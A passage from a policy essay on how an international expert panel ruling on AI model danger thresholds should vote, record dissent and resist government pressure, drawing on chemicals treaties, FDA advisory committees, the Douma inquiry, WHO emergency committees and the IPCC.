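Many people in the Indian state of Kerala blame the insecticide endosulfan for deaths and illness. In 2008 India alone blocked its listing under the Rotterdam Convention, according to *India isolated in Rome for playing into industry hands*. When the Stockholm committee considered endosulfan in October 2010, India's member again refused to agree, so the committee voted. Tupper, writing for the campaign group Pesticide Action Network in *Dispatch from Geneva 4*, counted 24 votes for a ban, none against and 5 abstentions. Centre for Science and Environment's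 *India holds on to Endosulfan* names only four abstainers, from Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China. Since 29 members attended, the fifth was probably India's member, who The Hindu says had dropped out of the discussion.

The committee could only recommend a ban, but its vote meant that the member countries had to consider one when they met in April 2011. They had never voted on a listing, and Pesticide Action Network said they strongly resisted doing so. The group also thought that India would surely have lost a vote. India then agreed to a ban with exemptions for particular uses, most ending in 2012 and a few lasting until 2017, and richer countries pledged money to help developing countries switch to alternatives. The Hindu reported that the ban would still bind India only if India ratified it. Later in 2011, the members of the Rotterdam Convention also listed endosulfan.

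To get endosulfan listed, supporters had to accept up to six more years of some uses, a good deal of spending, and a ban that India, its main opponent, could still decline to ratify. This was still a much better result than chrysotile's, and it came six months after the committee's vote. India gave way partly because it could no longer block the listing by refusing to agree.

A committee that is allowed to vote may still choose not to. In 2013 India's member objected to work on another pesticide, dicofol, and the committee set the matter aside without consensus, according to AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (2013). The member countries didn't list dicofol until 2019. They held their first vote on a listing in 2015, after India blocked a ban on the wood preservative pentachlorophenol. The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned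 after UN negotiations* gives the result as 94 to 2, with 8 abstentions.

The clearest comparison between the treaties is how they handled the pesticide chlorpyrifos in May 2025. Delegates agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention, but days later, at the same event, they failed to agree to share information about it under the Rotterdam Convention. The comparison isn't perfect, because some delegates thought the Stockholm rules on trade were sufficient. Countries that can't block a ban also seek exemptions instead. The Stockholm ban came with a long list of them, many of which the review committee hadn't considered necessary, and one delegate said such requests made the committee's work "seem irrelevant".

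The Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule has a rationale. Under Article 22, which the Council of the European Union quotes, a listing takes effect for every member on a date that the conference sets. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country in India's position can stay out of a listing. A government that can't opt out of a decision afterwards will reasonably want a veto beforehand. But a veto is most valuable to whoever prefers the outcome when nobody agrees. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the chemical then stays unlisted, which suits an asbestos exporter.

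### Twenty members and one model

The voting rule affects how likely the experts are to identify a dangerous model. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of the panel's 20 members independently has an 80 percent chance of judging it correctly. The chance that exactly k members are right is C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. Adding this up for k from 11 to 20 shows that a simple majority would find the danger about 99.7 percent of the time. A two-thirds rule requires at least 14 votes, so the sum starts at 14 and the chance falls to about 91 percent.

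Suppose three members vote no whatever the evidence, because their governments or future employers expect it. The other 17 then have to supply all the yes votes. The last two rows of the table cover the opposite problem, in which the model is harmless and perhaps three members always vote yes to hurt its developer.

| Model and members | Simple majority (11 votes) | Two thirds (14 votes) | Unanimity (20 votes) |
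|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, all independent | Finds the danger 99.7% of the time | 91% | 1% |
| Dangerous, three always vote no | 96% | 55% | 0% |
| Harmless, all independent | False alarm 1 time in 1,800 | 1 in 540,000 | Practically never |
| Harmless, three always vote yes | 1 in 90 | 1 in 13,000 | Practically never |

A two-thirds rule, often recommended as the cautious choice, guards only against false alarms here, and those were already rare. It also gives three captured members a 45 percent chance of keeping a dangerous model from being flagged. Under a simple majority, it would take seven captured members to have the same chance. Unanimity is unworkable because a single captured member can block any finding.

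A simple majority seems the better rule for the experts because a wrong clearance is harder to undo than a false alarm. If the panel required two thirds to clear a model, as a further guard against wrong clearances, three members who always voted against clearance would leave a harmless model's status unresolved 45 percent of the time. Rival developers and their governments would then have a strong reason to capture those three. It would be simpler to hold one vote by simple majority and count a tie as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, which fits the rule that the developer bears the burden of proof.

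The table overstates the panel's accuracy because real members don't make independent mistakes. They read the same trial, and 15 of them depend on what the five readers tell them. Suppose that one time in ten the testers miss the prompts that bring out a model's abilities, and that each member then has only a 30 percent chance of being right, compared with about 86 percent the rest of the time. Members are still right 80 percent of the time on average, but a simple majority now misses about one dangerous model in 10, compared with about one in 400 when mistakes are independent. Adding more members would hardly help, since they would all read the same bad trial. A second trial by other testers would help much more.

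The unanimity column is misleading in the other direction. It is calculated as if members never talked, but a panel that works by consensus will talk until it agrees or gives up. A committee of 13 that voted independently, like the members in the example, would be unanimous only about 5 percent of the time. American drug committees are unanimous on a quarter of questions or more, partly because some questions are easy and partly because members influence one another.

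### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration unintentionally tested how panel members influence one another when it changed how its advisers vote. Until 2007, they voted aloud one after another, giving their reasons as they went. The agency worried that later voters were following earlier ones, and in August 2007 it told committees to vote simultaneously. Members now explain their votes afterwards. The votes stayed public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, and only the order changed.

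In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Newham and Midjord used the change to estimate how much members had copied one another. They concluded that about half of the advisers were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that advisers did so in about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn. On a panel of 20, that would be about two votes, which could decide a close case.

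*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, suggests that the change also improved the discussion. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 45 percent to 26 percent, or to about 32 percent after adjusting for differences between the meetings. The researchers also used software to measure how widely the conversations ranged. After 2007, members covered more ground, asked one another more questions and shared the speaking time more evenly. The broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The researchers think this happened because members who can't see how the experts vote before casting their own votes have to find out beforehand what the experts know.

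The recommendations may have improved as well. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees endorsed and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious kind of warning, a third of those from the old system later needed one, compared with 9 percent of those from the new system. Committees recommended about the same share of drugs in both periods, so they hadn't become stricter.

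This is encouraging, but every committee switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The agency was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, which the researchers controlled for as well as they could. There were too few withdrawals to be sure that the difference in them was real, though the difference in warnings is harder to dismiss.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one FDA panel for heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple copying should instead pull late speakers towards the majority, but the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would have had the most effect. Whatever the explanation, a threshold panel should draw the speaking order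 at random for each case rather than let the seating plan decide it.

### The case for consensus

The main argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out a decision they have accepted. At the 2023 conference, China objected to voting on matters of substance because it makes a minority subject to the majority, which it said harms everyone. An American observer warned of a troubling precedent and wanted more effort to secure consensus, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries. If a conference of states outvotes either government on an AI threshold, the threshold may not apply where it is most needed. The General Assembly approved the UN AI panel's members by a wide margin, but that did not win over the United States.

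The other argument is that a veto forces the majority to listen. African farmers use the pesticide fenthion against the quelea, a bird that eats crops. For ten years, a few countries that had no good alternative blocked its listing under the Rotterdam Convention. They all accepted the listing in 2025, and one experienced observer wondered whether technical help with other ways of controlling the birds had changed their minds. A majority vote in 2015 would have been quicker, but the majority would have had less reason to help. Consensus also gives some protection when a confident majority is wrong, because a single member who has spotted a flaw in the trial can insist on an answer.

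These are good arguments for trying to reach consensus, but weaker arguments for requiring it. Delegates in the chrysotile dispute have no technical question left to settle. They have had the same evidence for nearly twenty years, and a government defending its mines has no reason to let anyone persuade it. Voting doesn't seem to have driven countries away from the Stockholm Convention, which has 186 members to Rotterdam's 167. This is weak evidence, because Stockholm also offers its poorer members money and Rotterdam doesn't. But a ten-year delay was tolerable for a bird pesticide, and it would outlast several generations of AI models.

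### A rule for each vote

The charter could give the experts ten days after the readers report to look for a finding that everyone can accept. After that, the chair would have to call a vote. Both chemicals treaties make voting a "last resort" without saying when that point has been reached, and in 2023 the opponents exploited this for hours. A fixed deadline would prevent this dispute. The members would vote simultaneously and give their reasons in writing afterward.

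A finding should require a majority of the members entitled to vote on that case. If six of the 20 members have recused themselves, a majority of the remaining 14 is eight votes. A rule that still demanded 11 votes would require 79 percent of them to agree. A developer could then make a finding against it less likely by funding several members' laboratories, so that they had to recuse themselves. The charter would also need a minimum number of voters, perhaps twelve, so that a handful of people can't decide a case.

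A finding takes effect unless two thirds of states reject it. Under such a rule, the six countries that opposed listing chrysotile in 2025 could not have blocked it. States do have to choose the numbers in each threshold that depend on value judgments, and they should spend longer seeking consensus on these. If they haven't agreed after six months, they could vote under the two-thirds rule that the ozone treaty uses for adjustments.

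The panel's default number would apply until the states decide. This matters more than the exact majority, because a government could no longer get the result it wants by blocking a decision. Some governments will refuse to join on these terms, especially those with large developers to protect. They might accept if they could opt out of a number they had voted against, as India could with endosulfan, but an opt-out would endanger other countries more with AI than it did with a pesticide. India's endosulfan mostly stayed on Indian fields, whereas a model that its home country has exempted can be downloaded anywhere. A state that opts out to set a laxer threshold should therefore have to give reasons and face penalties, just like any other country whose threshold is laxer than the panel's.

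## Recording and protecting disagreement

If the panel votes 12 to 8 that a model has crossed a threshold, eight competent people think the panel is wrong. The charter has to say whether they can publish their reasons, and what a staff scientist can do if she thinks the panel has left out an awkward result. Most organisations prefer to appear united, but people whose complaints go unanswered inside an organisation often take them outside it, and the public then argues about a cover-up as well as the evidence.

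### Whales

The member governments of the International Whaling Commission have banned commercial whaling since 1986. During the ban, the Commission's scientific committee of about 100 people spent more than eight years, according to the United Nations, working out how hunting could safely resume. Its *Revised Management Procedure* allowed no hunting of any population below 54 percent of its natural size, and its quotas would have let populations grow to more than 70 percent. The committee backed the procedure unanimously.

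In May 1993 the governments declined to adopt the procedure, and the committee's chair, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned. In his letter, quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if its unanimous recommendations "are treated with contempt". He had spent more than a third of his working time on the committee the previous year.

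Hammond was right to call the governments' reasons political, since most of those governments opposed whaling however many whales there were. Taylor replied a few days later, in *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, that adopting the procedure would have been "just as much a political act". He also complained that outside scientists could hardly follow the procedure. He was right that adopting it would have been political, because no population model can settle whether people should kill whales.

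The Commission's official reason was different. In its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), it accepted the scientists' procedure but barred its use until governments had agreed on inspections and several other steps. This reason had some basis, because the Commission had recently learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches on a large scale. But the governments never finished the other steps. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Five countries proposed a way to resume commercial whaling at the Commission's meeting in autumn 2026, but the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

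Governments could set aside an AI panel's unanimous finding in the same way. Requiring them to publish their reasons for overruling the panel would help, but the whaling governments could have met that requirement by saying that more work was needed. The charter should allow that reason only if governments also set a date after which the finding takes effect.

### Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent a fact-finding mission. In March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. Its mandate did not include identifying who had done it.

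Two months later, a group that disputed accounts of chemical attacks in Syria published a leaked document by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, who had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The mission's final report did not mention his study.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of an early draft, objected too. Whelan (2026) writes that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also failed to mention that certain chlorinated chemicals were no more abundant in the samples than in nature.

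According to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), on the blog Al-Bab, OPCW managers said they had told Henderson to give his study to a new team that would identify the attackers, because it bore on a question outside the mission's mandate. Al-Bab, which is very critical of the dissenters, adds that the final report dealt with most of the material in Whelan's draft. Whelan had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

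But the managers handled the complaint badly. Whelan says he wrote to the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 and got a reply in June that addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In a later lawsuit, the OPCW itself submitted an email in which an aide passed on Arias's instruction "to not engage with this person".

After the leak, Arias ordered an inquiry, and the investigators interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson had given outside professors a USB drive containing highly protected files, and that Whelan had discussed secret material with staff who had no need to know it. It called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated", but the investigators lacked the evidence to say that either man had put the document online. The inquiry concerned secrecy,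 so it could not settle whether Henderson was right about the cylinders.

A separate OPCW team took up that question and spent two years examining 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. OPCW (2023) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one had killed 43 named people. The report also covers whether rebels could have staged the attack and how else the cylinders could have got there. The team pursued scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested, but found nothing concrete to support them.

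The two sides still disagree about the episode. Whelan believes a few senior officials corrupted the science to suit powerful governments. The OPCW maintains that two men with incomplete information could not accept that the evidence was against them. A panel convened in 2019 by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks, sided with Whelan, and the foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) objects that many inspectors had no part in the final report. Syria and Russia called the attribution team illegal, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

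In late 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies, ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process when it punished Whelan. It awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had originally sought. His supporters announced that he had been right about Douma, although Al-Bab points out that the case was about disciplinary procedure.

The evidence about the attack itself favours the OPCW. Syria refused to let the 2023 team visit the site, and the team belonged to the accused organisation. But it used outside forensic institutes and explained its reasoning at length, and the dissenters have not produced a comparable account of how anyone staged the scene. The dissenters do have a good case on procedure, because the OPCW did not fully answer the staging theory in public until more than three and a half years after the leak. If the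 mission had attached both objections to its 2019 report, with a few pages of reply, there would have been little reason to leak them.

Some people would have alleged fraud anyway. Since 2013, Russia had been promoting claims that rebels faked chemical attacks, and no annex would have stopped it. But the organisation's silence also drew in critics with better motives. One dissenting inspector told a UN meeting in early 2020 that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard (United Nations, 2020). An organisation should be able to keep someone like that inside the discussion.

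### WHO's emergency committees

WHO kept its committee members' names secret during the swine flu pandemic but has since become much more open about disagreement. On 22 January 2020 an emergency committee met to advise whether the new coronavirus in China was a "public health emergency of international concern", then WHO's highest formal alert. China had reported 557 cases and 17 deaths. The members split about evenly and were still divided the next day. Some thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only choices were yes or no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January, when he did so on the committee's advice. By then China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries.

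WHO announced the split at the time, so there was nothing to leak. But the divided committee had produced the same result as one that saw no danger. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The eight-day delay probably mattered less than that suggests, because many governments did little even after the declaration. But a delay that long could let a developer release an AI model for download before a panel reaches a finding, which is another reason to count a tie as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.

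In July 2022 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee met about mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in countries that had rarely seen it. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway on 23 July, which he could do because the committee only advises him. It was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency without the committee's backing.

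He announced the numbers himself and explained his decision. More than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease, it was spreading in new ways that scientists did not understand well, and he judged that it met the legal criteria. WHO also published the arguments on both sides. Opponents pointed out that most cases were in a dozen countries and that few patients were severely ill, and they worried about stigma because most patients were men who had sex with men. Supporters expected further waves and thought the world had a duty to use every tool it had.

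Many people disagreed with WHO Director-General Tedros, but his advisers' arguments were published. An AI panel should publish its arguments too, but it shouldn't let one official overrule the experts, because governments would then need to pressure only that person.

### How the AI reports handle disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a global scientific consensus on AI, and its procedure gives the chair a lot of discretion. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Industry and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also comment. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility.

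Giving the writers the final say helps make a report readable, since no government can delay a sentence. But if a nominee objects and the writers disagree, readers may never know. The interim edition of May 2024 did better by including a short section of differing views. In it, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such section.

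The United States is absent from the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries and organisations, although an American official had served on the panel for the first full edition a year earlier. *Time* reported that the American government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether American experts disputed a finding or the government didn't want its name on an international report. The difference matters because readers could learn something about AI from an expert's objection, but not from a government's general dislike of such reports.

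The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also supposed to record disagreement, but its July report carries a disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The wording nearly matches a disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, an earlier report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, so it probably doesn't reflect a specific disagreement among the panel's 40 members.

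The disclaimer is reasonable for a survey of everything from farming to child safety, because no 40 people would agree on every sentence. But a minister can't tell from it whether one member doubts a minor point about translation software or fifteen doubt the warnings about loss of control. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers, want the panel to publish how it handles minority positions, how much agreement it counts as consensus, and how confident it is in each claim. The panel could publish all three by its next annual report, which is due before a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

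In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that a separate advisory council could add footnotes of dissent to the panel's report and amend the text by a two-thirds majority. The footnotes are a good idea, but the scientists who did the work most need the right to add them. If only the council can dissent, readers will see the political objections and miss the technical ones.

The UN AI panel's disclaimer wouldn't work in a finding that stops a product from being sold, because the developer's lawyers would ask which points the members didn't endorse. A threshold finding answers one question about one model, so the panel can reasonably ask every member to accept it or explain why not.

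### Tools and what they cost

A threshold panel should publish its vote count every time, since this is the easiest way to record disagreement. But a count shows only how many members agreed, not how sure they were. Suppose each of the 20 members estimates the chance that a second, better trial would confirm the finding. If all 20 put it at 60 percent, the panel votes 20 to 0. If 12 put it at 95 percent and 8 put it at 20 percent, the panel votes 12 to 8. Yet the divided panel is more confident on average, at 65 percent against 60. The panel could also publish all 20 estimates without names, and giving one would take each member about a minute.

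Publishing how each member voted is more useful but riskier. Pham-Kanter could measure how industry ties affected drug votes only because the FDA's records show how each member voted. But a member from a country that punishes disloyalty might vote differently if her government could look up her vote the next day. The panel could give the named votes to its conflicts tribunal at once and publish each member's votes when her term ends. A former member could still be denied a visa or a grant in retaliation, so the tribunal should be able to extend the delay.

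In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, so an AI panel should do the same.

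Officials can also drop a finding's stated level of confidence when they present it. In its 2023 report on Douma, the OPCW claimed only reasonable grounds to believe its conclusions. Presenting the report in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, Arias (2023) said that the work "proves" the attack could not have been staged by placing the cylinders by hand. He may be right, but a critic could now attack the stronger claim. The charter should require anyone who presents a finding for the panel to use the published wording.

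A *minority statement* is a signed dissent that appears with the decision it disagrees with. Writing and answering these statements takes time, so the charter should limit them, perhaps to 500 words submitted within five days of the vote. A member might also sign a statement written by her government or a former employer. But her dissent would be visible, and people would soon notice if she dissented every time a decision went against one company.

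Members who would be in danger if they signed a dissent need another way to publish it. The tribunal could publish it without a name, as the WTO's rules require for its judges' individual opinions, after checking that the member has no conflict of interest. Readers would have to trust the tribunal's check, so unsigned dissents should be an exception. The tribunal should also remove anything that would help someone build a weapon. Neither the majority nor the developer should decide what to remove, because both would be tempted to cut the dissent's best argument.

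None of this helps staff, who don't vote. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an employee who disagrees with a decision file a "differing professional opinion". A small group of reviewers examines it, including someone from a list of names the employee supplies. An AI panel has few staff, and they would probably all know the person complaining, so its reviewer should come from outside. The reviewer would see every file and have 30 days to report publicly whether the panel left out a relevant result and whether its finding deals with that result adequately, but would not decide who was right about the model.

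Having a reviewer for complaints gives one more person access to dangerous material, and a government or a developer could encourage a stream of complaints to wear the panel down. The reviewer should be able to reject a repeated complaint in a paragraph. Complaints shouldn't suspend a finding, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to find someone to complain.

Staff also need protection from punishment, including after they leave. The charter should prohibit any penalty for a complaint made to the reviewer, even if the complaint turns out to be wrong, and let the tribunal reverse any penalty imposed. The protection shouldn't cover someone who posts the novice trial's best prompts online. An employee who performs badly might file a complaint to avoid dismissal, and the panel would then have to show the tribunal that it had other grounds for dismissing them. That is a nuisance,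 but a flawed disciplinary process can be worse, as Whelan's case shows. The OPCW punished him improperly, which gave its critics a court victory that they could present as proof they were right about chlorine.

### A specimen minority statement

This invented statement concerns the trial described earlier, in which 36 of 200 novices succeeded with the model and 20 of 200 without it. The panel found that the model had crossed the threshold because the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in the success rate was about 14 percentage points, above the limit of 10.

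> Minority statement on the finding about Model R, adopted by 13 votes to 7
>
> We accept the published figures and the method of calculating the interval. We object to including the results from one of the five laboratories. Of the 40 novices who used the model there, 14 succeeded, compared with 22 of 160 at the other four. Recordings show that the instructor answered questions from the novices who had the model, which the protocol forbids. Without that laboratory, the model adds about 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 9.7, and has not crossed the threshold. We will support the finding if a repeat at that laboratory, with a new instructor, gives a similar result. None of us has a tie to the developer.
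>
> Ingrid Solberg, Daniel Okoye, Mei Tanaka

> Reply of the majority
>
> The instructor answered nine questions, mostly about where to find equipment. Dropping a laboratory after seeing its results would let either side choose the answer. The finding stands, and we have ordered the repeat.

The dissenters begin with what they accept, so nobody can quote them as rejecting the whole trial. They also name a test that would change their minds. Suppose four of the 40 novices without the model succeed in the repeat, as before. If seven or fewer of those with the model succeed, the interval for the whole trial drops below 10 and the model passes. If eight or more succeed, the finding stands, though it would be much weaker with eight than with 14. Only three of the seven members who voted no signed the statement. The other four may have had different reasons, or none they wanted to defend in public.

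### Whether published dissent helps the developer

The developer of Model R would put this statement in its press release, its legal challenge and a letter to its home government. It would say that seven of the 20 experts doubted the finding and that three of those seven think the model is safe. The three had said only that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but few readers would notice the difference. If the developer wanted delay, making the question look open could be enough, even if it didn't win the argument.

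The panel would probably lose some public support each time it published a divided vote. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about disagreement among scientists mostly had negative effects, such as lower trust or belief. Telling them about technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, mostly did no harm.

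The usual argument against hiding dissent is that it comes out anyway, and does more damage when it does. Douma supports this, but cases like it are a biased sample, because we don't hear about dissent that never leaks. Some organisations must have hidden disagreements for decades without trouble. But hiding dissent would be unusually risky for an AI panel, because its members would come from rival countries, its evidence would come from companies with large legal budgets, and many people would have both copies of its documents and a reason to leak them.

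A better reply is that a published dissent is easier to answer. When Henderson's study appeared online, the OPCW had no prepared response, and outsiders could imagine that it was hiding more. In the Model R case, the majority's answer appears on the same page as the dissent, and the repeat will test the objection within weeks. If the dissenters are right, the panel can learn of its mistake before the developer's lawyers find it.

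The legal danger is easier to remove than the public one. The charter should state that a finding adopted by 11 votes binds a developer as much as one adopted by 20, and that a minority statement is never grounds for suspending a finding. The developer could still use the dissenters' arguments to challenge the trial, but its own experts, who would have the trial data, would probably have thought of them anyway.

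## Withstanding government pressure and admitting errors

A developer that loses a case can attack the finding. A government can attack the panel itself. Governments have six main levers over an expert body, and they have used all of them:

- Money: the United States withheld its 2024 dues to WADA, about $3.6 million, in a dispute over how the agency had handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers.
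- Secretariat: in early 2025 NASA, the American space agency, ended the contract for the office that supports the climate panel's work on cutting emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal.
- Agenda: in March 2026 some governments refused to approve the agenda of a climate panel meeting until it included the dates of the panel's next reports, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records.
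- Approval of text: in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed the climate panel to soften its conclusion that people were affecting the climate, and delegates settled on the word "discernible".
- Membership: in 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have the climate panel's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. A year later the US government backed his rival, Rajendra Pachauri, who won by 76 votes to 49. The memo doesn't prove that Exxon got its way, since many developing countries wanted Pachauri too.
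- Withdrawal: on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, including the climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart. The text is in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

Five of these six cases involve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments and works by consensus.

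### How governments approve the IPCC's text

Hundreds of volunteer scientists write each IPCC report from published research. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final one. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the *Summary for Policymakers* line by line. A sentence stays only if no government objects, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support, so a delegate can remove a true sentence much more easily than insert a false one. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

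*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compares drafts of the summaries with the final texts. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent. In one summary that the team tracked throughout, most of the changes came before the final meeting, as its authors revised the draft for clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting tended to add examples, shades of expert judgement and policy-relevant points. Summaries shrank when the subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped run the working group whose summary they tracked, so they had an interest in finding that the process works, though they did report the exceptions.

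The best-known exception came in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary of the report on cutting emissions included charts that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries. Some governments feared that others would use the groups to allocate duties in the coming Paris talks, and the charts were removed from the summary. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, suggested that the "Summary for Policymakers" was really a summary by policymakers. The charts remained in the longer report, which few ministers read.

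Governments should comment on the panel's methods and thresholds but have no power to approve its findings. A long climate summary can still be useful without some of its charts, but deleting one sentence from a threshold finding could remove the panel's conclusion.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also weaken a report by deciding when it comes out. The IPCC's seventh assessment will have three main reports, on climate science, impacts and cutting emissions. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three by late 2028, when the members of the Paris Agreement will finish their second *global stocktake*. This is a review of progress that guides national targets. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

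India says it wants scientists from developing countries to be able to participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia objects to dates driven by "the political priorities of a select group", and to asking small government offices to review several huge reports almost at once. These are real difficulties, but most countries, including the poorest, backed the earlier dates at the IPCC's 2025 meeting in Lima, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that supports those dates. They thought dedicated help would include more people than a delay would.

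In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on dates for the IPCC's reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They did narrow the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. All four put the first report in April or May 2028. Two finish the others by October 2028, one puts the report on cutting emissions in February 2029, and the one closest to what Saudi Arabia and India want puts the last two in April and July 2029.

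The dispute then spread to the budget, which also needs consensus. Some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable over another. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has, a Chilean delegate explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Scientists working on the reports had warned about both the funding and the timetable in an open letter, according to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

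Early on 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed a partial 2027 budget for the IPCC. Its chair, Jim Skea, called the budget a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice". The IPCC's press release was more positive, and Robert Vautard, who co-chairs its climate science group, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor electricity and internet connections would keep them out of an online meeting. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than 10 had managed to take part.

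In April 2026, Skea said the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Governments then postponed the decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later reports will get them without having won a vote.

Delay would defeat an AI panel even more easily, since developers replace their models quickly. The charter should set the deadlines so that nobody has to agree on them at a meeting. If governments can't agree on a new budget, the old one should continue automatically.

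### The United States and the IPCC

The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a country leaves when it stops taking part. The United States had attended every plenary meeting since 1988, but it missed one in March 2025 and another that October. It nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. It has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC, roughly $67 million, but paid nothing in 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March that the IPCC's trust fund would run out by 2028 at current rates of income and spending.

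The science has suffered less than the budget. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions, nominated by other organisations. Universities formed an alliance to pay for their travel, and philanthropies helped. The American government has lost its say over the wording of the reports. It had also cut its contributions in 2017, but other countries paid more to fill the gap, and it later resumed them.

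### The Himalayan glaciers

A panel under this much pressure can come to treat every government's objection as an attack. The IPCC made this mistake in 2009 with a government objection that was correct.

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. Many of them are far too thick to melt by then. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. The same passage appears to garble an estimate by a Russian glaciologist, who had written that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by four fifths by 2350. During the review, the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, and another reviewer had doubted that it held for some of the largest glaciers, but it stayed in the report.

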